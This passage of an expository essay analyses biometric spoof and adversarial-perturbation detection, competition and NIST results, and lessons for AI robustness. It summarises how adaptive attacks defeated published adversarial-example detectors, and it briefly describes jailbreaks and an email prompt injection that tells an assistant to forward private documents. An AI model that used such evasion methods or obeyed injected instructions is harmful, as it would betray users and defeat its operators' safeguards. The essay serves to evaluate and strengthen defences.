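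A bank could also run the three specialised detectors side by side. Deb and colleagues tried this by taking the highest of the three attack scores, again rejecting no more than 0.2% of bona fide images. The combination caught only 57% of spoofs and 85% of adversarial faces, probably partly because the three detectors shared one allowance of false alarms, so each needed a stricter threshold. If the bank instead let each detector reject its own 0.2%, the three together would catch at least 93% of the spoofs and 99.9% of the adversarial faces in these known attacks, while rejecting at most 0.6% of bona fide images.

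But the adversarial faces in GrandFake were designed to fool recognizers. An attacker who knows about the spoof detector will try to fool it too, and Zhou and colleagues' joint attacks showed how well that can work. A high detection rate on GrandFake therefore does not show that a detector can withstand attacks designed to fool it.

### Training on perturbed fingerprints

Adversarial training means attacking a model and retraining it on the resulting examples to make it more resistant to such attacks. Galli, Gravina and colleagues (2023) used it in *Adversarial liveness detector* to improve a fingerprint spoof detector. They hoped the training would make the detector rely on the important parts of a print, because adversarial perturbations exploit minor details that mislead the network.

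Casula and colleagues describe the training in three steps:

1. The designers took a network trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on live and fake fingerprints, varying the brightness and similar properties of the images.
2. They perturbed both live and fake prints with their strengthened version of DeepFool, then trained the network on the original and perturbed prints together.
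3. They trained it on the same prints once more, without the variations in brightness.

Including perturbed live prints in the training data should limit the rise in BPCER, because the network also learns to keep accepting a real finger when small changes make it look fake.

The detector came first of 23 entries in the "Liveness Detection in Action" track of the 2021 fingerprint competition. That competition used ordinary fakes, so the result suggests that training on perturbed prints can help against them. It is not proof, because the winning entry differed from its rivals in other ways too. Training the same network with and without perturbed prints would be a fairer comparison.

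The competition also did not test the detector against an attacker who had adapted to it. Casula and colleagues' summary reports no attack recalculated on the finished detector. The group's conference slides from the same year come closer to such a test, because they describe repeated attacks on a retrained detector. But an adaptive attacker would also try other methods, and many published defences in machine learning have failed against such attackers. Even the 2025 competition's robustness challenge calculated its changes on a surrogate rather than on each entrant's detector.

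The linear detector from earlier shows why resisting perturbed fakes can raise BPCER. A change of 0.02 per pixel can add 2 to its score. If ordinary fakes score at most −1, perturbed fakes can reach +1. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 would stop all of them, but it would also reject every rightful user whose finger scores between 0 and 1.

Adversarial training tries to avoid this drawback by changing the detector's weights so that it relies on a few strong differences between live and fake fingers. This gives an attacker less to exploit than adding up thousands of faint differences would. It works only if strong differences exist. If only faint traces separate a good fake from a live finger, a detector that ignores them will miss the fake even without any adversarial changes.

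### Datasets that contain both

Research on faces has gone further in combining the two kinds of attack, mainly by building larger datasets. Kong, Wang and Li (2022), in *Digital and Physical Face Attacks*, reviewed 32 datasets and found very few attempts at joint detection. They considered the approach promising because another group had found that a detector trained on both spoofs and deepfakes performed better on unfamiliar data than one trained on either alone, though the reason was unclear. The finding also does not settle whether training on adversarial perturbations helps detect spoofs, because making a deepfake does not require calculating anything against the target system.

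Early datasets covering both physical and digital attacks merged older collections. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection*, warn that a detector trained on such a mixture may learn to recognise particular people or backgrounds instead of attacks. Their dataset, UniAttackData, therefore includes every type of attack for each person. A larger successor, UniAttackData+, follows the same principle.

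| Dataset | People | Live samples | Physical attacks | Adversarial attacks | Other digital attacks | Attack types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrandFake | 96,817 | 341,738 images | 128,112 | 116,641 | 202,921 | 25 |
| UniAttackData | 1,800 | 1,800 videos | 5,400 | 10,706 | 10,800 | 14 |
| UniAttackData+ | 2,875 | 18,250 videos | 55,950 | 266,576 | 356,571 | 54 |

Fang and colleagues give 6,400 physical attacks for UniAttackData, but their test protocols add up to 5,400, the figure in later papers.

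UniAttackData has two protocols. In Protocol 1, the training and test sets contain all kinds of attack. Protocol 2 leaves one kind out of training. One version trains on digital attacks and tests on physical ones, and the other does the reverse. Both versions treat deepfakes and adversarial images as a single digital category, so neither shows the effect of training on adversarial images alone.

The usual measure is the average classification error rate (ACER), the mean of APCER and BPCER. A detector that guesses at random has an ACER of 50%. Researchers who use this dataset normally pool all attacks into one APCER, although ISO/IEC requires separate figures.

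### When training leaves out a kind of attack

An ordinary detector performs much worse when a kind of attack is left out of its training data. The table combines results from Fang and colleagues with results from *DINO-VPT* (Gallin-Martel, Feng and colleagues, 2026). *DINO-VPT* also gives the later figures for MTFace, the method that won a 2024 competition on this dataset.

| Detector | ACER, all kinds in training | ACER, one kind left out |
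|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an ordinary image network | 1.35% | 34.60% |
| CDCN, designed for spoofs | 1.40% | 34.33% |
| Fang and colleagues' detector | 0.52% | 22.42% |
| MTFace, ResNet-50 with simulated traces | 0.20% | 1.49% |
| DINO-VPT without simulated traces | 2.52% | 16.55% |
| DINO-VPT with simulated traces | 0.07% | 0.63% |

The largest improvement came from simulating the missing attacks. Gallin-Martel and colleagues altered images of live faces during training and relabelled them as attacks. They distorted the colours to imitate a print, added ripples to imitate a screen, and created mismatches between a face and its shape to imitate a deepfake. MTFace used the same basic network as the method in the first row and also simulated traces.

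The detector may do worse on new attacks than these results suggest, because Gallin-Martel and colleagues chose which traces to simulate, and how often, according to the kind of attack each test left out. A bank could not do this, because it does not know what the next attack will look like. On spoofs from unfamiliar datasets, the detector's average error was 9.71%, far above the 0.45% for physical attacks on UniAttackData.

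Part of the error comes from the threshold, which Fang and colleagues set on development data that contained only familiar attacks. When one kind of attack was left out, ResNet-50's ACER was 34.60%. A threshold chosen on the test data would have given equal error rates of 19.48%, so the network could distinguish the new attacks better than its ACER suggested. But the bank would need examples of the new attack to find that threshold.

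The 2024 competition shows how much of the burden can fall on rightful users. *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 136 teams entered the competition, which used both protocols, and 13 reached the final.

| Rank | Team | APCER | BPCER | ACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MTFace | 0.93% | 3.75% | 2.34% |
| 2 | SeaRecluse | 0.40% | 6.47% | 3.44% |
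| 3 | duileduile | 5.52% | 5.50% | 5.51% |
| 5 | VAI-Face | 0.26% | 34.01% | 17.13% |
| 7 | SARM | 0.50% | 53.89% | 27.20% |

Eight of the 13 finalists rejected more than a third of live faces. VAI-Face let through the fewest attacks, but it would reject about 3,400 of every 10,000 legitimate users, compared with 375 for the winner. MTFace guarded against such rejections by giving live faces more weight in training, up to five times as much as attacks when the training data had no physical attacks.

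SARM's high BPCER again seems to come from its threshold. Its detector gave a random live face a better score than a random attack about 98% of the time, yet it rejected more than half of the live faces. A shared detector therefore does not have to have such a high BPCER, but a designer who sets the threshold using the wrong attacks may not notice the problem until customers complain.

### Does training on one attack help against the other?

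In *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced UniAttackData+ and argued that no single rule can reliably separate real faces from such varied attacks. The 2025 competition that followed provides some evidence on whether one defence can stop both kinds. Teams trained their detectors on simpler attacks, and the organisers tested them on more advanced ones. According to Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UniAttackData+*, 137 teams entered and 12 reached the final.

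Some entries still used different methods for different attacks within one system. *A Generalizable Face Security Detection Method* describes an entry that looks for unusual texture to detect synthetic faces and broader image features to detect 3D masks, then combines the two results.

Another finalist trained almost entirely on perturbations. In *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection*, Balykin, Polevoda and colleagues (2025) started with 839 live images and 21,528 attacks, only 231 of them physical. They kept an attack only if it closely matched a live image of the same person. This removed every physical attack and nearly all the face swaps. Of the 7,918 attacks that remained, 93% were adversarial. The detector nevertheless had an ACER of 2.10% on the hidden test.

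The average could hide a serious failure on physical attacks, so this may be weaker evidence than it looks that training on perturbations helps against spoofs. About 8% of the attacks in UniAttackData+ are physical. If the hidden test had the same mixture, a detector that missed half of the physical attacks and made no other errors would also have had an ACER of about 2.1%. The method was also sensitive to how closely the attack and live images were required to match. A slightly closer or looser requirement raised the error on the validation data from about 1% to between 6% and 8%.

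There is better evidence that training on spoofs helps a detector catch adversarial images, at least when the training also includes simulated deepfakes. In one of Gallin-Martel and colleagues' tests, the detector trained on live faces, physical attacks and simulated deepfakes, but no adversarial images or imitations of them. The published accuracy and ACER imply that it missed about 200 of the 21,506 digital attacks in the test. Even if all of these were adversarial, it caught about 98% of the adversarial images. When the simulated deepfakes were left out of training, ACER on the same test was 19.23%.

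The simulated deepfakes may have helped because of how Fang and colleagues built the dataset. They made both the deepfakes and the adversarial images by altering only the face and putting it back into its original background, so both may carry traces of the same editing. The adversarial images also predate DINO-VPT, so nobody designed them to fool it.

The evidence supports the first view on one important point, since Deb and colleagues' spoof detector showed that learning the traces of spoofs gives little protection against perturbations. It supports the second view as a way of designing defences. Simulating an expected attack and training on it worked for prints, screens and deepfakes, and Galli and colleagues' competition win suggests that perturbations can be useful training material too. But this protects only against attacks that the designer anticipated or that happen to leave similar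 traces.

### A robust recognizer still accepts a perfect copy

The bank could leave its spoof detector alone and make the recognizer robust instead. That would help against glasses with a pattern calculated to fool the recognizer, but not against a good copy of the customer's face.

Suppose x is a genuine picture of the customer that the recognizer accepts, so s(x, T) ≥ t. If the recognizer is robust to changes of up to ε per pixel, it must also satisfy

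s(x + δ, T) ≥ t, whenever no pixel of δ exceeds ε.

Let c be the picture the camera takes of an attacker's copy. If c differs from x by no more than ε at any pixel, the recognizer must accept it. For a perfect copy, δ is zero and c is the same as x, so no recognizer can accept one and reject the other, however it is trained. Robustness can even help a forger, because a robust recognizer must also accept copies with small flaws.

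The same limit applies to a spoof detector that sees only this image, since d(c) = d(x) when the two images are identical. Detecting a perfect copy requires evidence from outside the image, such as a response to an unpredictable request. Spoof detectors can still work because real copies are seldom perfect.

Combining face matching and attack detection in one network does not remove the problem of unfamiliar attacks. *Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection* (2025) describes such a network, with the attack detector connected to an intermediate layer. Its average accuracy was 72.36% on a type of digitally altered face that was missing from its training data.

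If a bank hardens both the recognizer and the spoof detector, each may reject more rightful customers. In the earlier example, the bank's FNMR was 3% and its BPCER 2%, so about 95% of rightful customers got in at the first attempt. If hardening raised both rates to 5%, and the two models erred independently, about 90% would get in.

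## What the history of spoof detection teaches about AI robustness

Designers of spoof detectors have faced changing attacks for more than twenty years. Matsumoto's team fooled fingerprint devices in 2002, and a series of public competitions has compared fingerprint spoof detectors since 2009. Researchers who defend other machine-learning systems have met some of the same difficulties. Experience from both fields helps researchers decide how to test a defence and how far to trust a good result. It helps less with building a defence, because a biometric system can measure physical facts about whoever is at the sensor, and many AI systems have nothing similar to measure.

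### Old attacks are a poor guide to new ones

Fingerprint researchers once had evidence that fakes made without the victim's full cooperation were less of a threat. In the 2013 competition, the winning detector was 77.4% accurate when the fakes came from cooperating people and 95.9% accurate when they came from prints left on paper. Casula, Micheletto and colleagues recount this in *Towards realistic fingerprint presentation attacks* (2022), then test ScreenSpoof, a newer method in which the attacker copies a print from a photograph of the victim's phone screen.

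The order was reversed in the 2025 competition. Orrù and colleagues tested the three spoof detectors entered on two scanners, and all three accepted more ScreenSpoof fakes than conventional ones.

| Detector | Scanner | Conventional fakes accepted | ScreenSpoof fakes accepted | Real fingers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIIOV | Dermalog | 7.12% | 46.21% | 0.86% |
| JIIOV | Green Bit | 6.61% | 48.84% | 1.83% |
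| UNIFESP | Dermalog | 8.19% | 13.24% | 13.31% |
| UNIFESP | Green Bit | 15.40% | 28.07% | 2.17% |
| Dermalog | Dermalog | 1.24% | 40.27% | 1.83% |
| Dermalog | Green Bit | 3.25% | 57.53% | 0.86% |

JIIOV's detector had the best overall balance in the competition, yet it accepted almost half of the ScreenSpoof fakes. A bank choosing by results on conventional fakes would have picked Dermalog's detector and avoided UNIFESP's, which did best against ScreenSpoof on both scanners. Dermalog had trained its detector on its own images from the Dermalog scanner, but the detector's acceptance rate for fakes on that scanner still rose from 1% to 40%.

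The two groups of fakes used mostly different materials, so the copying method may not account for the whole difference. One material appeared in both groups. Before any perturbation, JIIOV's detector accepted 8% of the conventional fakes made from it and 58% of the ScreenSpoof ones, among the images that Orrù and colleagues counted in their adversarial test. This suggests that the copying method mattered, although the 58% comes from set F, whose results contain errors.

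A realistic version of an attack can also behave differently from a laboratory version. Casula and colleagues made fake fingerprints from prints that volunteers left on clean screens, and later from prints on phones in ordinary use, and tried both kinds on the three best detectors of the 2019 competition. On one scanner, a detector with hand-chosen features accepted 33% of the clean-screen fakes and only 1% of the others. Two deep-learning detectors accepted under 1% of the clean-screen fakes but just over 9% of the others, mostly because of one material. On a second scanner, all three detectors accepted 15% to 20% of the clean-screen fakes and almost none from phones in ordinary use. Testing only clean-screen fakes, which seem like the worst case because everyday screens give smudged and overlapping prints, would have underestimated the error rates of two of the three detectors on the first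 scanner.

New conditions can cause errors without any new attack. Dermalog also entered a detector for fingers photographed with a phone. It was at least 95% accurate on three phone models, all represented in its training data, but it rejected 93% of real fingers photographed with a fourth, unfamiliar model.

### Attacks designed for the defence

The fakes in the 2025 competition were not aimed at any kind of detector, except for the perturbations in the robustness challenge. A determined attacker would study the detector first. Researchers who work on adversarial examples have more experience testing against such attackers, and most of the published defences they re-examined did badly.

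Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten published methods for detecting perturbed images. They tested each method against an attacker who did not know about the detector and, if it passed, against attackers who did. Two detectors trained on perturbed handwritten digits caught at least 98% of the unaware attacker's attempts. When Carlini and Wagner designed the perturbations to fool both the detector and the classifier, every attack succeeded, and the perturbations were only about a tenth larger.

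Another of the ten detectors switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the network's answer stayed the same. It caught 95% of attacks on small colour photographs when the attacker did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to get around it failed, as it still caught 60% of the altered images. They then calculated each change to fool many fixed versions of the randomised network at once, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported a working defence. The method had some value because it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large on colour photographs, but people still could not see them.

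A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by leaving the attacker without a usable gradient. For instance, a defence might clean up the image with a step g that has no gradient and pass the result to the classifier f. If the step changes the image only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can run it as usual but ignore it when calculating the gradient:

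∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

The approximation is good enough over many small steps. With this and related methods, Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the seventh. The other two defences used adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues still classified 47% of attacked colour photographs correctly when no pixel changed by more than about 8 steps on a 255-step scale.

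Researchers responded by testing their own defences against adaptive attackers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) checked whether such testing had solved the problem.

| Study | Defences examined | Share of defences with adaptive tests at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | Close to none | All 10 defeated |
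| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | About a third | 6 defeated completely, 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | Nearly all | All 13 circumvented |

The designers of those 13 defences had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues succeeded with simpler attacks, but had to adjust them for each defence, and no single strategy would have worked against all 13. A standard set of attacks can therefore expose a weak defence but cannot show that a defence is strong. The 2019 guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* likewise calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient.

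Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random. They allow that some of the ideas may still have merit. But the pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads).

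### Measuring the complete system

UNIFESP's complete system in the 2025 competition stopped nearly all attacks but also rejected nearly all legitimate users. Its spoof detector rejected only 7.46% of real fingers, so it doesn't explain the failure. Orrù and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the detector and the recognizer, either in the features they use or in how the designers calibrated the scores. Testing the spoof detector alone would not have revealed the problem.

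The competition's accuracy figure barely showed it either. For each comparison of a rightful user with their own template, the organisers ran two comparisons with strangers and two with attacks, so a system that rejected everyone would be right four times out of five.

| System | IAPAR | Rightful users rejected | Sum of the two | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone | 0% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
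| UNIFESP | 0.22% | 99.69% | 99.91% | 79.92% |
| Dermalog | 50.69% | 18.84% | 69.53% | 75.84% |
| JIIOV | 16.47% | 19.16% | 35.63% | 89.54% |

A system that rejected everyone would have scored higher on accuracy than Dermalog's entry, but it would rank last on ISO/IEC's relative rate, which adds the rate of accepted attacks to the rate of rejected genuine users.

Dermalog's results give another reason to test the components together. On the company's own scanner, its detector accepted 1% of conventional fakes when the organisers tested detectors alone, but 98% when they tested complete systems. A difference that large probably comes from how the program in the second test calculated or reported its liveness score, rather than from differences between the fakes.

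A US government evaluation of face systems produced a milder case. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that two of the 15 passive detectors, which do not ask the user to do anything, stopped every attack. One stayed within the 3% limit for rejecting real users on two of three phones, and the other exceeded it on all three. Certification schemes can guard against this by limiting both accepted attacks and rejected real users. The revision history of *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passwordless login, records a 5% false reject rate in 2020 and, in 2021, levels that allow an IAPAR of up to 15% or 7%.

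The same check applies to other AI defences. When Carlini and Wagner tried the two detectors trained on digits on colour photographs, the detectors had to flag 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of the attacks. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every request is hard to misuse, but it also can't help legitimate users.

### The worst attack at a fixed false-alarm rate

A test that counts both missed attacks and false alarms can still mislead if it pools all the attacks. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a NIST test of 82 face spoof detectors from 45 developers, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of bona fide images, then reported the share of attacks it missed separately for each type. They also did the reverse, allowing 1% of attacks through and reporting the false alarms.

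The table gives the results for concealers, who try not to be recognised. Each figure comes from the detector that did best on that attack and measure, so one row may include results from two detectors. NIST withheld the names of most attacks that few developers could detect, partly to discourage developers from tuning their products to the test.

| Attack | Images | Attacks missed at 1% false alarms | False alarms when 1% of attacks get through |
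|---|---|---|---|
| Protective face mask | 1,209 | 0% | 0% |
| Type 5 | 256 | 0% | 0.05% |
| Printed or displayed photo | 1,417 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| The same photos, zoomed in | 1,417 | 6% | 5.2% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 5% | 1.4% |
| Type 9 | 6,473 | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| Type 2 | 105 | 12% | 3.5% |
| Type 1 | 3,310 | 13% | 15.1% |
| Type 7 | 4,629 | 14% | 3.5% |
| Type 4 | 619 | 62% | 19.1% |

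If someone ran the best detector for each attack and pooled all the images, the overall miss rate would be about 10%. Type 4 attacks get past the best detector 62% of the time, but the overall rate obscures this because they make up only 3% of the images. As the last column shows, even the detector that catches 99% of type 4 attacks with the fewest false alarms would flag about one honest person in five.

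Carlini and Wagner gave similar advice for adversarial detectors. They point out that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags an ordinary image, or useless if it flags many. They recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Even a 1% false alarm rate can be too high when attacks are rare. If 100 of every million logins are attacks, a detector that catches all of them and flags 1% of the rest raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. The right threshold therefore depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of error does. Ngan and colleagues suggest limiting false alarms at an automated border gate, where such attacks are rare, and limiting missed attacks for bank accounts.

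Combined scores can also reward qualities unrelated to security. In one ranking at the 2025 fingerprint competition, the organisers averaged accuracy with speed and compactness. JIIOV's detector, at 83%, was less accurate than UNIFESP's and Dermalog's. It still came first among the entries for fingerprint scanners because it took 27 milliseconds per image, while theirs took 152 and 560 respectively.

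"Worst case" means something weaker in biometrics than in adversarial machine learning. In a spoof test, it means the worst of the attacks that someone thought to try, because nobody has a way to list every possible fake finger. Perturbation researchers can define a complete set of attacks, such as every change of up to ε per pixel, and for some models they can prove a bound that covers the whole set. One defence guarantees 39% accuracy on small colour photographs against any change of less than 4 out of 255 steps per pixel. Real attackers can make larger changes, however, which the proof doesn't cover.

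### A detector is another model to attack

A model with a detector still needs to be robust, because the detector can make mistakes too. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detection methods, and the least effective were those that used a second neural network, or extra layers in the original one, to spot perturbed images.

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is closer in difficulty to classification than many researchers still thought. They had considered detection easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, without working out the right answer. The proof considers a classifier that can answer "reject" instead of naming what a picture shows. Such a classifier is robust around a picture x if it names x correctly and, for every picture within a distance ε of x, either gives the right name or rejects.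 Rejecting x itself counts as an error, so a system can't succeed by rejecting everything.

Let ε be 8 steps per pixel, and let x̂ be a version of x that somebody has changed by at most 4 steps per pixel. The following procedure always recovers the right name without rejecting anything:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a name, use it. The name is right because x̂ lies within 8 steps of x.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search the pictures within 4 steps of x̂ for one that it accepts. At least one exists, because x is among them.
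3. Use the name the detector gives to the picture found. That picture is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from x, so the name is right.

A detector robust to changes up to ε therefore yields a classifier robust to changes up to ε/2. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust to changes up to ε/2 yields a detector robust to changes up to ε.

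The search in step 2 is impractical. Each pixel can take 9 values within 4 steps, so a picture of 10,000 pixels has 9¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ neighbours, a number with more than 9,500 digits. Nobody could check them all, and for a neural network no known shortcut is guaranteed to find an accepted neighbour. The proof therefore doesn't provide a practical way to build robust classifiers.

Tramèr used it to check the published claims for 14 detectors. In 12 cases, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. One detector's figures implied 75% accuracy on attacked colour photographs, while the best robust classifier managed 30%. Another paper reported good results on handwritten digits even for changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, which would let an attacker turn one digit into another.

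The proof does not rule out any of the 12 claims, since a detector's designers might have made a breakthrough without noticing. Tramèr doubts this because nobody knows how to make a classifier robust by using more computation when it classifies an input, and existing robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of training data rather than computing power. Passing the check is also weak evidence of robustness. A 2019 detector by Roth and colleagues was one of the two whose figures raised no suspicion, but it was among the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented.

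The result covers only changes that a proper measure of distance can describe. It excludes patches that an attacker may place anywhere, because two patches in different places do not combine into one patch. It also does not cover ordinary spoofs, because under the definition above, a system that identifies a photograph of a customer as that customer has answered correctly.

The proof is relevant to a liveness classifier, which answers "live" or "fake". A bank could add a third answer for fakes with calculated changes, hoping to avoid making the classifier itself robust. But if the extended classifier withstood changes of up to ε, it could in principle be used to build a two-answer classifier that withstood changes of up to ε/2.

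### Measuring something new

A spoof detector has an option that the proof does not consider, which is to collect different evidence. Let z be a reading from an additional sensor and e(z) its score. The system now requires

d(x) ≥ u and e(z) ≥ v,

so the attacker has to fake both the picture and the reading. Suppose one mask in five gives a picture that no classifier can tell from a real face. Retraining on the same kind of picture cannot get APCER below 20% without rejecting real people who look identical. If the new sensor catches nine in ten of those masks, 2% remain.

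In Matsumoto's experiments, electrical sensors usually stopped the older fake fingers but accepted the gummy ones. The extra measurement therefore made spoofing harder for a time, but not impossible.

Recent measurements of how much a new sensor helps are hard to find. Ngan and colleagues list several candidates, including near-infrared light, depth sensing and flashing lights, but tested only software on ordinary pictures and videos. Their results still show that detection depends on what the camera records. Every detector made more errors when they zoomed in on photo attacks to hide the edge of the print or tablet and the attacker's hands. Many detectors also did better with a video than with a single picture, although the video test included only 54 replay attacks.

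Retraining and better software can help until a detector reaches the limit of what its pictures contain. In the NIST test, adding up the scores of four good detectors on the same picture worked better than the best single detector on every type of impersonation attack, so each detector had evidently missed some evidence in the pictures.

Extra sensors make systems harder to test. Laboratories can run ordinary recognizers on stored images, but ISO/IEC considers it generally impractical to store and replay synchronised signals from several sensors. Even a slight change in the hardware can make earlier measurements useless. A new sensor also protects only against attackers who have to get past it. Someone who injects data behind the camera may be able to supply a false sensor reading along with the false picture. NIST's current digital identity guidelines therefore add requirements for detecting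 injection. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* describes a certification body turning those requirements into checks for assessors.

### Where the comparison fails

Whether a living person is at the sensor is a physical fact, so a system can check it by measuring warmth, depth or movement without relying on the picture. Some other AI systems can also check their input against a separate measurement, as when a driverless car compares its camera with radar. But many AI systems receive only a file or a piece of text. If an AI assistant reads an email with a hidden instruction to forward private documents, no physical measurement can show whether the instruction is legitimate.

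The closest substitute is to record where the text came from and refuse to follow instructions from outside sources, much as a bank might check for a virtual camera instead of examining the face. This does not help against jailbreaks, because they come from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. Deciding whether a request is harmful also takes judgement, whereas a laboratory always knows which test fingers are fake.

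The effort and money needed for an attempt also differ. Casula and colleagues found that half of their photographs of phone screens in ordinary use were useless, and that a fake made from a good photograph often failed anyway. The testing laboratory iBeta, which measures spoof detectors against the ISO/IEC standard, limits the materials for each fake to $30 at its first level of testing and $300 at its second, according to its *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*.

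If a defence fails once in a thousand independent attempts, an attacker who needs a new $30 artefact for each attempt would spend $30,000 on average to succeed. With automated prompts at a tenth of a cent each, the average would be $1. A failure rate that is tolerable for a fingerprint scanner could therefore be far too high for a chatbot, unless its operator limits the number of attempts.

The gap is narrower when an attacker can reuse an artefact, as Casula and colleagues did by scanning each fake ten times. But a fake finger normally copies one person's fingerprint, and somebody has to carry it to a scanner. Once someone finds a prompt that defeats a language model, anyone can paste it into any copy of that model.

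Attempts that take little effort help defenders as well as attackers. ISO/IEC estimates that a proper statistical analysis of fake fingerprints would require presenting them to a sensor hundreds of thousands of times. The developer of a language model can run that many prompts automatically and repeat them after every change to the model.
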